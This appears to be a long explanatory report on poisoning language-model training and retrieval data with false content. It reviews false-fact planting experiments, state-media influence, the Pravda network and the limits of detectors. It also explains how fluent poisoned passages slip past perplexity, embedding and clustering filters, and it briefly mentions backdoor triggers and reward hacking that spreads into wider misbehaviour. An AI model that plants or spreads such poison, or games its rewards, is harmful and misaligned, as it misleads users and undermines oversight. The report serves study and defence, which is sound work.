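A model could pass the direct test, by scoring the true capital above the false one, and still make a bad decision. In runs with 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each passed in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed the smallest model's choice from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The test records only which answer scores higher, so it doesn't show how much the true capital's lead has shrunk. In the cases that the smallest model passed, the average lead had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 on the researchers' scale, leaving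 the two answers almost tied.

### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. In January 2020, posts there said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had reported legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

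The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on misleading posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. (The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of Qwen.) The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts for each of three training runs.

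Of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, 15 contained the false claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected text. The number varied considerably between runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12). Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson.

Only seven of the 15 answers repeated 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so the models often kept the story without the original figure. To separate the figure from the story, the researchers wrote new passages that paired either count with either description of what the police did.

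| Passages in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row covers only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs. A fact-checker who looked only for the wrong number would catch none of the answers in the second row.

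False numbers can also keep affecting decisions after a model stops repeating them exactly. The researchers asked how many people police had charged, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure was 24. As training continued, models exposed to the false posts gave the false figure of 183 less often, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3. Yet wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many replies changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds. The false posts explain only part of the error, since models trained on neutral text also drifted upward, reaching 68 wrong results, compared with 48 for models trained on the corrected posts.

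### Correcting the fact

Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them on the true ones. Afterward, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Clean models given the same extra training picked it in 88.4% of games.

The corrected models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, even when the group contained both the true and false capitals, so either belief would have led to the same answer. The false capitals won on only 25 of 825 boards, so the models had not retained a hidden belief in them.

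The failure was much milder when the original training had added false statements alongside the true ones, with the poisoned models' accuracy in the game falling only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. Even clean Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to play after the same extra training, so the clearest evidence comes from three runs with a small Qwen model. The result may also depend heavily on how the researchers swapped the capitals.

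Further training on text that excluded the affected countries didn't remove the false answers either. Qwen models gave the false capital in 146 of 165 answers afterward, up from 121. For the bushfires, putting better information in the prompt worked well. When a prompt explained the difference between charges and broader legal action, all 12 answers from models trained on the false posts omitted the arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong count.

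### Effects beyond the false claim

Training on a narrow set of documents can change how a model behaves on other subjects. *Believe It or Not* describes a model trained on false claims that a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, had performed unusually well in trials. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model brought up the drug and its invented results. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data made this less common. A few false pages in a very large corpus might not have this effect at all.

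Training on a single false fact can also make models worse at telling real places and organisations from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports this effect in models while their scores on three general tests stayed about the same. But *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that planting facts with synthetic documents can reduce a model's abilities and make its preferences less consistent.

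In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, a Qwen model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than the original model on a broad knowledge test, but only 0.31 points lower than a matched control trained on true capitals. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training, though without the control it would have been easy to blame the falsehoods.

Training a model to give bad advice on one subject can lead it to give bad advice on others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examined models trained to give unsafe medical advice, which also gave unsafe advice about home repairs. How often a model gave unsafe medical advice predicted how often it gave unsafe repair advice, and the relationship was similar across model families and sizes. One explanation is that training on bad advice teaches a model to act like someone who gives bad advice, whatever the subject.

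Planting beliefs to prevent this kind of spread may not work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a model that later learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, from misbehaving more generally. The attempt used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but they did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

The same mechanism might allow someone to influence a model without publishing anything false. Suppose many documents use the place names, prices and job titles of the 1950s, all accurate for the time. A model trained on them might start answering unrelated questions as if it were still the 1950s. Similarly, a model might adopt a character after training on harmless biographical details that together describe it. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the problem, because each could be true.

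## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

When researchers plant a false fact in a model, they know which documents it trained on and can compare it with a model that never saw them. Outside the laboratory, an investigator usually starts with a chatbot that has just repeated a falsehood and has to work backwards. To show that false content in the training data was responsible, the investigator has to:

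1. rule out live retrieval, because the chatbot may simply have found the claim on the web;
2. show that the content was in the training corpus; and
3. show that it changed the model, which would have answered differently without it.

Even then, it only counts as poisoning if somebody published the content in order to influence models.

No publicly documented case seems to meet all these conditions. The strongest evidence about training data concerns Chinese state media, which the government produced for human readers. The best-known case, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, looks more like a deliberate attempt to influence AI systems, but nearly all the evidence of its effects comes from chatbots that could search the web.

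### Telling training from retrieval

The most direct way to check whether an answer came from training or from a web search is to switch off search and ask again. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a computer with no internet connection. It is harder with a commercial chatbot, because the user can't always tell when it has searched. A link in the answer suggests that it has, though a system could also attach a link to an answer it would have given without searching.

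Dates can sometimes show whether a model learned a story in training or looked it up, because training can't have taught it a story that appeared after the developer collected the data. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that tracks misinformation, contains a clear example. When asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot answered that they reportedly had, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit in early March. No developer could plausibly have crawled the article, trained a model on it and released that model in about two weeks, so the chatbot must have looked it up.

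Researchers can test whether a text was in a model's training data by giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest. DFRLab tried this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word when given its first sentence. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times before the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model also reproduced much of a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary on the Iraq war.

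Some copy of the RT article was therefore almost certainly in Meta's corpus. But a model that can reproduce an article may still label it propaganda when someone asks about it, and DFRLab had no version of Llama trained without the article for comparison. So this test meets the first two conditions but does not show whether it meets the third.

An invented term can make a better test of data poisoning than a popular conspiracy theory, because nobody wrote about it before its inventor did. In April 2026, the journal *Nature* ran a feature about one such invention, a fictitious disease called bixonimania. A chatbot that describes such a disease may have retrieved a page about it or guessed from the name. Training becomes the likely explanation only if the model, without web access, reproduces details of the planted documents that it could not have guessed.

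The third condition is the hardest for outsiders to test. They would have to train a second copy of the model without the suspect documents, which is far too expensive for a large commercial model. The usual substitute is to train a smaller open model on similar documents and see whether it changes in the same way.

### Chinese state media, from corpus to answer

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to trace real content from a training corpus to a model's answers. It contains six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

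The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 531,000 newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, that they had traced to scripts from China's central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text from these articles. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with one of the articles that human readers would generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number that came from the Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher for some political subjects, reaching 24% of documents that contained certain keywords.

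Most of the matching documents were web pages that shared only some passages with the state-coordinated articles, often alongside unrelated material. Only 12% of all matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have removed only a small part of this text.

Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so in the second study the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the completions closely matched the real ending. The models reproduced these endings at least as often as those of common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The researchers also checked that the phrases were not simply easier to predict. This text was therefore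 probably in the models' training data, though the test doesn't show how much of it was there or whether it affected their answers.

Only the third study tested whether text of this kind changes a model. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other news articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, date and length
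- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length

The researchers post-trained every version of the model on the same English instructions, then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a version trained without the extra Chinese documents.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The original model said China was an autocracy when asked. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and called China a democratic country. The effect carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

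The versions differed only in their extra documents, so the experiment shows that those documents caused the change in this model. It provides weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers fed the articles to the model in one block at the end of its pretraining, and they note that later examples probably have more influence. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to counteract the articles. The researchers later replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely their method resembles commercial training. The 80% figure measures only how often the answers became more favourable, so a slightly more favourable answer counted as much as a complete reversal.

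The next two studies looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Models tend to draw more heavily on text in the language of the question, so state media should affect answers in Chinese more than those in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, the same political questions in both languages. They then translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants picked the more favourable one without knowing the language of the original prompt. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would produce.

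Using other models as judges, the researchers found the same pattern in all four commercial models they tested, with rates from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and the Chinese prompts again produced more favourable answers.

Live retrieval is unlikely to explain the human comparison, because GPT-3.5 normally answered without searching the web. But Chinese and English text differ in more than their state media content. Ordinary Chinese writers may be more positive about their own country, and a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages. The comparison shows that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not which training documents are responsible.

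In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that were each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that no other country's media would dominate text in that language. They asked four commercial models about each country's government, leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

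This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to check that the models weren't simply more positive about every country in some languages. They acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

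State media probably already influences commercial models. The researchers who report this influence believe it has so far been unintentional rather than deliberate poisoning. The scripted articles mostly date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and were written for newspaper readers. A model's answer can also be favourable to a government without being false.

The same mechanism could still work for a government that did want to influence models. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language used mainly in one country and with little other text online. State media also has an advantage because it is usually free to read, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind paywalls. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health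 communication, and not only government propaganda, can influence models in a similar way.

### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb and repeat it. Its main example was the Pravda network, which copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them automatically and republishes them on many near-identical sites. By early 2025 the network had 182 domains and subdomains targeting at least 74 countries and regions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

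The American Sunlight Project argued that the network's operators probably did not want a human audience, because they made so little effort to attract one. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and homepages sometimes failed to scroll. The site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At least half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

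That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that training data was the target. Search engines also use crawlers, and French government investigators had earlier found that the network tailored its pages to rank well in search results. The American Sunlight Project itself suggested two other motives, either of which could exist alongside grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people see their claims, or they may want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes claims seem more believable.

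The organisation also cited timing as evidence, saying that the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But a footnote in the same report dates the network's founding to early 2022, and NewsGuard dates it to April 2022, both before ChatGPT's release.

News reports often repeat the estimate that Pravda publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project produced this estimate by counting articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours each, then scaling up to the whole network. More than half of the 2,134 articles it counted came from one Serbian-language site, so a different sample could have given a very different total. The true figure could easily be higher, since the sample missed the US site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies or translations of one another, and a developer who removes duplicates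 would discard many of the copies.

NewsGuard then tested whether chatbots repeated the network's claims. It chose 15 false claims that Pravda had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a note of caution.

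NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating "retrieved data", but it also wrote about saturating training data. Some news outlets reported only the claim about training data, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The audit could not show that this had happened, because NewsGuard did not examine any training corpus. Seven of the eight chatbots that cited sources linked directly to Pravda articles, which suggests retrieval.

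It is also unclear how many of the false answers came from Pravda. Only 56 of the 450 answers contained a link to a false Pravda story. About 151 repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to such a story. The chatbots may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or accepted the premise of a misleading question.

NewsGuard could have separated these possibilities better by also asking about false claims that nobody had ever published. If chatbots had accepted those nearly as often, Pravda could hardly have been the cause. In 2024, NewsGuard had found a similar rate, about 32%, using claims created by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow. In January 2025, he told a conference there that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that he wants to influence models, but it doesn't show what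 Pravda's operators intended. French investigators linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

Other researchers soon challenged the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2025. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, most of them from Gemini. Pravda appeared as a source in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

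All 34 responses were to narrow questions about details that mainstream news outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that data voids explained these responses better than successful manipulation did. A data void is a subject on which there is so little reliable information that a search turns up poor sources.

The difference between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the questions asked. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and three others concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing its full set of prompts.

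Data voids are a plausible explanation of what the chatbots retrieved, but they don't rule out grooming. A propagandist can find a subject with little coverage and fill it with false pages, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. They also assumed that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to many kinds of question, but grooming might work best on obscure subjects. Because the researchers tested chatbots that could search the web, they could not tell whether Pravda had also influenced the models' weights.

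The network's content has at least reached Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, which would be about 0.002% of one monthly crawl of two billion pages. DFRLab argues that these pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this with Llama 3.1 because most of them appeared after that model's training data ended. Its report also cites the 250-document experiment, which tested whether documents could implant a trigger rather than a false belief.

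### What chatbots told Latvian voters

A much larger study suggests that the attention paid to Pravda may be misplaced. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The researchers recorded how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced:

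| Language and election | Answers citing such a source |
|---|---|
| Russian, Latvia | 34.6% |
| English, Latvia | 9.8% |
| Latvian, Latvia | 4.0% |
| Russian, Sweden | 20.9% |

A Russian-speaking voter in Latvia was therefore almost nine times as likely as someone who asked in Latvian to get an answer with such a source. The rates varied considerably between assistants, which suggests that developers' choices about sources affect them.

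Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others pointed to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids (topics with little reliable coverage) don't explain the result well. A more likely reason is that Russian state sites make up a large part of Russian-language search results, even when reliable coverage exists elsewhere.

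Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve and select sources. The share of answers with hostile sources did not rise before the election, which is evidence against a campaign timed to influence it, but weaker evidence against a long-running operation. The researchers also think Russia's past efforts to reach Russian speakers abroad made the problem worse in Latvia. The Swedish result suggests that the problem isn't confined to countries where Russian media has long been influential.

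Citing a state source also doesn't make an answer false. The answers were generally factual, although the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported similar concerns. Such citations are a retrieval problem, which a developer can reduce by changing the sources its system uses.

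### Half a million answers a month?

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* is the most ambitious attempt to measure the effect on the public. It estimates, in four steps, that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month.

| Step | What the organisation did | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
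| 1 | Multiplied the share of people who use chatbots for news by each country's population | Assumes that each person makes one visit a month |
| 2 | Used Google Trends to estimate what share of these visits concerned Ukraine | People may search for different subjects from those they raise with chatbots |
| 3 | Multiplied the visits by the average number of prompts per chatbot visit | The average covers all subjects |
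| 4 | Took about 18% of the resulting answers as Russian-influenced | The figure comes from a test with questions that ordinary users may not ask |

Dividing 504,060 by 18% gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine each month across the EU. For Germany, the organisation's figures imply that about 4% of people use chatbots for news, or about 3.4 million visits a month in a country of some 84 million. Dividing its German result of 126,710 Russian-influenced answers by the same 18% gives about 704,000 answers about Ukraine, roughly one for every five visits.

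That ratio depends heavily on the second step, because Google Trends measures a search's popularity relative to other searches. The organisation illustrates the method by imagining that people search only for "Trump" and "FIFA World Cup". If "Trump" is half as popular as "FIFA World Cup", it makes up a third of all searches. Real users search for many other things, so Ukraine's share depends on which other searches are included in the total.

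The 18% in the last step comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in five languages. It is the share of their answers that cited sources ISD attributed to the Russian state. The chatbots were more likely to cite such sources when the question was biased in Russia's favour. If ordinary users ask biased questions less often than ISD did, 18% is too high an estimate for the answers they get.

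The label "Russian-influenced" is also misleading, because a chatbot may cite a source only to dispute it. In the *Misinformation Review* audit, 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Applying that proportion here would reduce 504,060 answers to about 59,000. The two studies used different questions and looked for different sources, so this figure only illustrates how much the result depends on which answers one counts.

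The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate a conservative baseline. Some of its assumptions lower the number, most obviously that of a single visit per month. Others may raise it, so the words "at least" aren't justified. The number is better read as a rough guess at how often EU users get an answer about Ukraine that cites a Russian state source. The 18% figure it depends on comes from counting citations, so the estimate isn't evidence about training data.

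### Falsehoods published for crawlers

Some opponents of AI publish falsehoods specifically for crawlers, as Poison Fountain does, so their aim is much clearer than that of Pravda's operators. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found traces of machine-generated text in Common Crawl and FineWeb, which is some evidence for the second condition. Their findings don't depend on live retrieval, but they don't show whether any model learned something false.

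## Why is false content harder to find than a tampered file?

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a commercial model, because a developer who has the whole training corpus might still fail to recognise planted documents. A tampered file is easier to find because comparing hashes works whatever the file contains, even if it is in a language that nobody at the company reads.

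### No reference copy of the truth

To check a statement in the same way, a developer would need a stored record of what is true. A training corpus contains only other documents, which may also be wrong. If 40 pages list a bridge as open and one lists it as closed, that one may be the only page that somebody updated after a flood.

The text alone doesn't settle the matter either. Several people might have published the sentence "The solar system has nine planets":

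- a textbook author in 1998, when nine was the accepted number
- a teacher who never heard that astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006
- a planetary scientist who rejects the 2006 definition
- a comedian playing a man who can't let Pluto go
- an adversary who wants a model to miscount the planets

A program that reads only this sentence has to treat all five cases alike. A full page contains more clues, such as a date, a joke or an argument, but an adversary can add those too, so the text doesn't reliably show why its author wrote it.

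A developer who tried to make a model accurate by removing every false statement, whatever the motive behind it, would also remove satire, old newspapers and articles that quote a false claim to refute it. The motive matters once the developer finds a falsehood, because a planted claim is a reason to search for others from the same source, while an honest mistake may be a one-off.

Churina and colleagues note that developers update models on corpora that inevitably mix verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation. They add that existing filters target spam and toxic text and are not designed to find plausible contradictions of established facts.

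### A limit on detectors that read one document

Suppose a detector reads one document at a time and either flags it or lets it through. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned documents that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean documents that it flags. Let *P* be the probability distribution of clean documents, which gives the chance that a randomly chosen clean document has any particular text, and let *Q* be the distribution of poisoned ones. Then, for every such detector,

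TPR − FPR ≤ *TV*(*P*, *Q*)

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of poisoned and clean documents differ. It is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the share of poisoned documents that fall in the set and the share of clean documents that do. The texts a detector flags form one such set, so the gap between the shares of poisoned and clean documents it flags can't exceed *TV*. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

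This inequality is the single-document case of a more general result about hidden behaviours, which Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024).

For example, suppose the two groups differ only in tone. The clean documents are 60% neutral, 30% chatty and 10% angry, while the poisoned ones are 60% neutral, 20% chatty and 20% angry. The distance is 0.1. A detector that flags every angry document catches 20% of the poison and wrongly flags 10% of the clean text, and no other rule based on tone achieves a larger difference between those two rates. If the developer can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can flag only one angry document in a hundred, which catches 0.2% of the poison.

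The adversary chooses *Q* and can bring it closer to *P* by writing pages that resemble ordinary ones. How close *Q* can get depends on the claim. Clean pages almost never say that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, so a detector with some built-in knowledge of geography could flag most pages that do. But local newspapers report bridge closures every week, and a false report looks much like a true one.

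To reach the limit, a defender would also have to know both the clean and the poisoned distributions, but they don't know what the adversary will write. Pichler and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible examples is unlimited, no detector works against every way of poisoning a dataset. For any detector, some combination of clean data and poison reduces it to guessing, even if the defender knows the clean distribution perfectly and the poison differs from it substantially. The result doesn't rule out detectors built for particular attacks.

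Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a planted pattern is indistinguishable from a natural one without assumptions about how the data is structured. They build a detector whose guarantees hold if the planted pattern is the strongest in the dataset. That may be reasonable to assume for a trigger, but a false claim about one bridge is unlikely to be the strongest pattern in a web corpus.

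*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues more optimistically that no poisoned item can be statistically interchangeable with clean data, so a test can find the difference. It reports low false-positive rates on image datasets. The test needs some clean data for comparison, and the paper leaves open how much. These findings are compatible with the impossibility result. A page that teaches a model something false must differ from accurate pages at least in its claims, but a test can use that difference only if its clean data shows what pages on the subject should contain.

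This applies to single documents. When a detector is used only to determine whether a whole collection contains any poison, the upper limit on detection performance in Pichler and colleagues' general result rises with the number of poisoned documents. So 250 pages that each look almost normal might still be detectable as a group.

### A million false alarms

Poisoned documents are also likely to be very rare, which makes even an excellent detector hard to use. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag:

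- 0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents
- 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one flag in 4,400 would be correct. Reviewing every flagged document at one minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and many of the clean documents would contain honest mistakes that look just like poison. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million.

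Even when nearly all the detector's flags are wrong, the developer could protect the model by skipping the review and deleting everything it flags. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

It would still be very hard to tell whether anyone had attacked the corpus. If the detector's errors were independent, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 1,000 between clean corpora, so nobody would notice an extra 225. The errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly either, because a detector that confuses unusual claims with false ones would delete the most text from disputed and thinly documented subjects, which have the least to spare.

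The example also makes favorable assumptions about the detector. By the inequality above, a detector can have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% only if the distance between poisoned and clean documents is at least 0.899.

### What common filters measure

Developers and researchers can choose from several kinds of automatic filter. Some use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts about similar things get similar numbers.

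| Filter | What it measures | Why a false page may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | How closely a page resembles examples of good text | The page may be well written |
| Perplexity | How unpredictable the wording is to a language model | The wording may be ordinary |
| Duplicate removal | Whether the same or nearly the same text appears elsewhere | Each false page may be worded differently |
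| Embedding outliers | How far a text's embedding lies from those of other texts | True pages cover the same subject |
| Spectral signatures | Whether an example lies far out along the direction in which a model's internal responses vary most | The false claim may have little effect on that direction |
| Activation clustering | Whether some examples form a separate group in a model's internal responses | False pages may be grouped with true pages on the subject |
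| Language model as judge | Whether a document breaks the rules in the judge's instructions | The judge may not know the fact, or the rules may not cover accuracy |

A quality classifier's score may depend more on the page around a planted text than on the text itself, as with the comments that Graf and colleagues planted.

Perplexity filters were originally meant to detect malicious prompts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how researchers adapted them to documents. A language model scores how hard each text is to predict, and the defender treats texts above a threshold as poisoned. This works on strings of random characters, which are very hard to predict, but a false sentence may be as easy to predict as a true one. A model that has learned about Everest may give the name "Mont Blanc" a low probability in a sentence about the world's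 highest mountain, but the score is an average over all the words in the text, so one unlikely name on a long page barely changes it.

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so they can miss a small change that makes it false. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on edits to a single number, such as changing a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings of the original and altered texts still had a similarity above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. According to the paper, no surface statistic measures whether a text is false.

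Spectral signatures and activation clustering work best on examples that share a trigger, as the poisoned chest X-rays did. False pages about a bridge share a claim but are otherwise almost the same as true pages about that bridge.

### Tests on fluent poison

Most of the relevant tests involve live retrieval from a fixed collection of documents, so they apply to pretraining only by analogy. The collections are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and the filters usually examine a few passages about one question, many of which may be false.

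The best-known attack of this kind, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), adds false passages, written by a language model, to the collection. When the researchers computed the perplexity of every passage, any threshold that caught most of the false ones also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones.

Mohanty and colleagues report the perplexity test's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a random false passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, but the test scored 0.25 on the Natural Questions collection and 0.12 on MS MARCO because the false passages were smoother than the genuine ones. A defender could instead flag unusually smooth text, but that would also flag genuine passages that are well written.

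In a newer test, reported in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) scored the false Natural Questions passages with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and got an AUC of 0.773, or 0.729 after a change described below. The difference from the earlier figure may come from the choice of scoring model or of clean passages. The filter was useless in practice. They set the threshold so that only about 1% of clean passages should exceed it, and none of the false passages did. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter would have missed more than 80% of the false passages. These were somewhat less predictable than the clean ones on average, but never extremely so.

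A clue in the false passages made other filters look better than they were. The released code for PoisonedRAG begins each false passage with the exact question it targets, which ordinary passages rarely contain. Kumar and Sahaym tested several filters with the question in place, then deleted it and tested them again. The system still retrieved 93% of the passages without the question for their target questions.

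| Filter | False passages missed, with the question | False passages missed, without it | Clean passages flagged, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Embedding outliers (DRS) | 85.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity combined with similarity to the question | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Clustering (RAGDefender) | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
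| Clustering (TrustRAG, first stage) | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% |

The combined filter in the fourth row comes from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which reported that the filter wrongly removed less than 6% of clean text in most cases, while plain perplexity filters removed much more. Kumar and Sahaym used their own version, so its results might differ somewhat from the original's.

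Clustering did best by a wide margin, probably because of the test setting. The attack adds five false passages for each question, all supporting the same answer, and the filters looked at ten passages at a time, so the false ones formed a conspicuous group. In a corpus of a billion documents, they would be scattered, and a false-positive rate of 15% would flag 150 million clean documents. TrustRAG's success was also fragile. On a medical collection, it missed no false passages at first, but it missed 82.7% after Kumar and Sahaym made them as long as the genuine ones. A rule that only counted words had perfectly separated the original false passages from the clean ones.

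Such clues may have inflated many published results. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poison containing the target question. Five others used poison that was unusual in length or contained repeated text. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate for the threshold they used, so readers can't tell how much clean text the defence would discard. Pichler and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024 about methods that look for hidden behaviours in trained models.

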